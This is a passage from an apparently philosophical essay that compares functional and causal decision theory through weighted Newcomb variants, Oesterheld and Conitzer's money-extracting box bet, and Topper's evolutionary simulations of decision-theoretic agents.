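In both cases, the predictor simulates the agent and lets the simulated agent believe it faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The other pair consists of a prize for anyone who uses CDT and an equal prize for anyone who uses FDT.

| Problem | Follower of FDT | Follower of CDT | Weight |
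|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | w |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | part of u |
| Prize for using CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 | part of u |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | part of v |
| Prize for using FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 | part of v |

To compare the theories, we multiply each score by the weight of the problem and add up the results. Apart from Newcomb's problem, every row puts one side exactly $1,000,000 ahead. We can therefore let u be the total weight of the rows that favour CDT, and v the total weight of the others that favour FDT. The lead of FDT over CDT is

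999,000 × w + 1,000,000 × v − 1,000,000 × u

FDT is ahead when u − v is below 0.999w. If u and v are equal, only Newcomb's problem affects the result, and FDT wins. But if w is 1%, u is 3% and v is 2%, CDT is ahead by $10.

The difference between u and v has to be small compared with w, and w may be tiny. If Newcomb's problem has a weight (w) of one in a million, and prizes for CDT have a weight (u) of one in 100,000, then v must be within about 10% of u.

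Every problem has a mirror image, but the two need not have equal weights. A comment under the post describes "Bad Decision Theory", which always does the opposite of what CDT recommends. Suppose someone tells an agent that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, when the reverse is true. An agent who follows Bad Decision Theory chooses B and gets the $10. Every honest offer has a dishonest counterpart, and if each pair had equal weights, Bad Decision Theory would do as well as CDT. The post sensibly avoids this by concentrating on cases where people have a decent model of the world. But it's sensible because experience shows that such cases are common, so experience should also determine u and v.

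People reward some styles of reasoning and penalise others. Examiners give marks for working, and many people distrust a friend who calculates what a favour is worth. Most of these rewards and penalties don't favour CDT over FDT, because followers of both calculate. Few people have heard of either theory, so rewards for using one of them by name must be rare, and they depend on who is judging. A follower of FDT may lose standing among academic philosophers and gain it among readers of LessWrong, and there is no reason why the two effects should be equal.

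The best reason to think u and v are nearly equal is therefore that both are small, or that most rewards for reasoning affect followers of the two theories alike. But this comparison leaves out other ways of deciding, such as habit. If people trust those who keep promises from habit more than those who calculate, habit may do better than either theory, even when all three lead to the same act.

Newcomb's Revenge also depends on deception. A follower of FDT loses because the simulation doesn't know what its answer is for. If the simulation knew that it might be part of Newcomb's Revenge, it would take both boxes, and so would the real agent, who would get $1,001,000. Defenders of FDT could therefore exclude problems in which anyone deceives a simulation. But an agent who knows about such possibilities may also change her answer to the ordinary problem. A comment under the post combines a small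 Newcomb's problem, in which the prizes are $1 and $1,000, with a version of Newcomb's Revenge that pays $1,000,000,000 to agents who would two-box in the small problem. One-boxing gains $999 in the small problem, so two-boxing is better if the chance that the billion is at stake is more than about one in a million. FDT therefore has no fixed verdict on the small problem until somebody specifies the weights of the two problems.

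### A bet that CDT recommends and loses

Some arguments against CDT don't depend on comparing its followers with richer people. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. A buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe that her prediction is correct with probability 0.75, and he has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

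Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so his average loss is

$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

The buyer could avoid the loss by buying nothing, as EDT recommends. Under CDT, however, the chance that a box is full can't depend on what he does now. Let p1 and p2 be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy the first or second box, and p0 his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. The first box is full with probability p0 + p2 and the second with probability p0 + p1. These add up to 1 + p0, so at least one is one half or more. A box that is full half the time is worth $1.50 on average, so CDT recommends paying $1 for it. Once he has paid, he thinks the box is probably empty.

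The seller can also make the buyer's loss certain. She makes her prediction on Sunday, and the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25, so he pays. Somebody who refused both offers would lose nothing.

The argument against CDT works whatever method the seller uses, as long as the buyer can't work out what she predicted. (If she went by nationality and he knew her rule, he could buy the full box and make a profit.) The method does affect what FDT recommends. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect theories that recommend one-boxing to recommend buying nothing, and FDT does so if the seller simulates the buyer. But if her accuracy comes from a hidden gene that influences which box people prefer, a follower of FDT treats the contents as fixed, just as he does in the smoking lesion problem. He then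 makes the same calculation as a follower of CDT, buys a box and loses $0.25 on average. The bet therefore supports FDT only when the prediction depends on the buyer's choice. EDT avoids the loss in both cases.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider, among other replies on behalf of CDT, that nobody can predict a follower of CDT well enough. But the seller needs to do only slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box she expects him not to buy. He will still want a box, and she will gain about 5.5 cents on average. People are often this predictable even when they try not to be. One rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

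A buyer who tosses a coin whose outcome the seller can't predict will make money on average. The seller can respond by watching him and emptying both boxes if he takes out a coin. CDT then tells him not to use the coin, and he is back in the original bet.

Other replies accept that the bet is possible. A causal decision theorist might call it irrelevant, which Oesterheld and Conitzer compare to objecting that a car was tested underwater. She might also argue that an agent can reasonably see things differently on Monday and on Tuesday. Causal decision theorists say the same about Newcomb's problem, where they would commit to one-boxing before the forecast and two-box after it. But the forecast explains that change, and nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday.

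CDT can also be changed so that the buyer follows on Tuesday the plan he would have committed to on Monday. He then would not pay the $0.20, but this change doesn't help if there is only the Tuesday sale. Another version replaces the buyer's single set of probabilities with several, and judges each option by the set that makes it look worst. Each box is probably empty under one of the sets, so he buys neither. This version still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The bet is therefore a strong argument against the standard form of CDT, but it doesn't prove that one-boxing is right.

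Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar fault in the story where Death predicts which city an agent will visit. An agent who follows CDT refuses to pay $1 for a truly random coin that would give him an even chance of escape. He believes that Death will find him, but when he decides, he treats Death's location as independent of his own, so he calculates that he has at least an even chance without the coin.

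Oesterheld and Conitzer also compare the incentives to offer each problem. A seller who can predict a follower of CDT gains by offering him their bet, so the bet could count for more as such sellers get better at prediction. People will hardly ever be offered Newcomb's boxes, so someone might agree that one-boxing is right and still keep CDT.

### Weights from an environment

One can simulate a population and see which theories spread, instead of assigning weights by hand. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated 10,000 agents playing a Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs. Each player got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other got 1. Before choosing, each agent received a signal that identified the other's type correctly 90% of the time. In every generation, 1% of agents reproduced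 and 1% died, with high earners more likely to reproduce and low earners more likely to die. A further 0.1% changed type at random.

At the start, a third of the population always cooperated, a third always defected and a third followed FDT. Topper treated the defectors as followers of CDT. At these payoffs, FDT followers cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT follower. In the first generation, FDT followers could expect 6.8 points per game, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they came to dominate the population. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, they always defected and did no better than CDT followers. They took over once the accuracy reached about 65%. They also took over when CDT followers began as a large majority, but when Topper turned off the random changes of type, the ratio of CDT to FDT followers stayed at about nine to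 one.

This game fails the swap test. The signal reveals an agent's type, and followers of FDT defect against unconditional cooperators whenever they recognise them. An agent that behaved exactly like a follower of FDT but sent a different signal would usually face defection. Part of FDT's success therefore comes from a reward for being the right type, which belongs in v, not in w.

Topper's second game, Newcomb's problem with glass boxes, doesn't have this flaw, because the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full. Let H be the larger prize, L the smaller one and p the predictor's accuracy. An agent who would take only the larger prize averages p × H + (1 − p) × L, and one who would take both averages L + (1 − p) × H. Taking only the larger prize is therefore better when p exceeds H / (2H − L). This cutoff is 67% when the smaller prize is half the larger, and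 about 53% when the prizes are 10,000 and 1,000. Topper ran the game with the latter prizes and an accuracy of 99%, and FDT spread very quickly. He then ran six simulations with random prizes and random accuracy above 50%. FDT soon dominated in three of them, all with an accuracy of at least 68.9%. When taking both boxes has the higher average, followers of FDT take both and do as well as followers of CDT.

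In a third game, players tried to guess two thirds of the average guess, and the population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. Topper's CDT players ignored one another's guesses, a restriction he admits may be rather shallow.

The simulations show which theory spreads for a given choice of games, payoffs and prediction accuracy. They can't show how common such games are, so Topper had to supply the most important weights himself. He argues that people are readable enough for the model to apply to them, and points to poker players, who study each other's faces. He left out the proud and sympathetic followers of CDT that Schwarz would build, who might have competed well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Because types spread according to their average earnings, a causal decision theorist can accept every result and still deny that it shows which act is rational.

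### Acts and commitments

A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* suggests that causal decision theorists are asking which act is most rational in a given situation, while supporters of FDT and UDT are asking which algorithm is most rational across all situations. On this view, Newcomb's problem seems paradoxical because a rational algorithm produces an irrational act. The commenter compares this with nuclear deterrence, where it may be rational to be ready to retaliate but not to do it. Another commenter finds it confusing that anyone would rather not die in a desert but prefer the algorithm that leaves them there. One reply is that "better outcome" could refer to the outcome of a single decision or the outcome of having the algorithm.

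An idealised predictor deserves no special weight in deciding which act is rational. The average wealth of one-boxers does not measure what the agent now choosing can still bring about, and Newcomb's problem would illustrate the difference between causes and evidence equally well if no such predictor could exist. Causal decision theorists should still worry about Oesterheld and Conitzer's bet, because the buyer comes to regret his choice by his own standard.

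If the question is which commitments or dispositions to have, an idealised predictor should count in proportion to how common similar predictors are, how well their forecasts track later choices and how much is at stake. An employer who hires on trust then counts for more than Omega. But someone choosing a disposition should also take into account problems that fail the swap test, such as drivers who rescue people who blush or a government that tortures followers of FDT. Schwarz makes this point about the engineer in his example, who would be wise not to build a follower of FDT where somebody was waiting to punish it.

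The restriction to extensional problems is more useful for the narrower purpose of measuring how good a theory's choices are, apart from the other effects of following it. A drug trial similarly gives the control group a pill that looks the same, so that patients' expectations don't affect the comparison. A predictor that responds only to what an agent would do is close to ideal for this purpose, because agents with the same policy then have the same prospects. How much a person would gain by adopting the winning theory would still depend on who was predicting her and what else they responded to.
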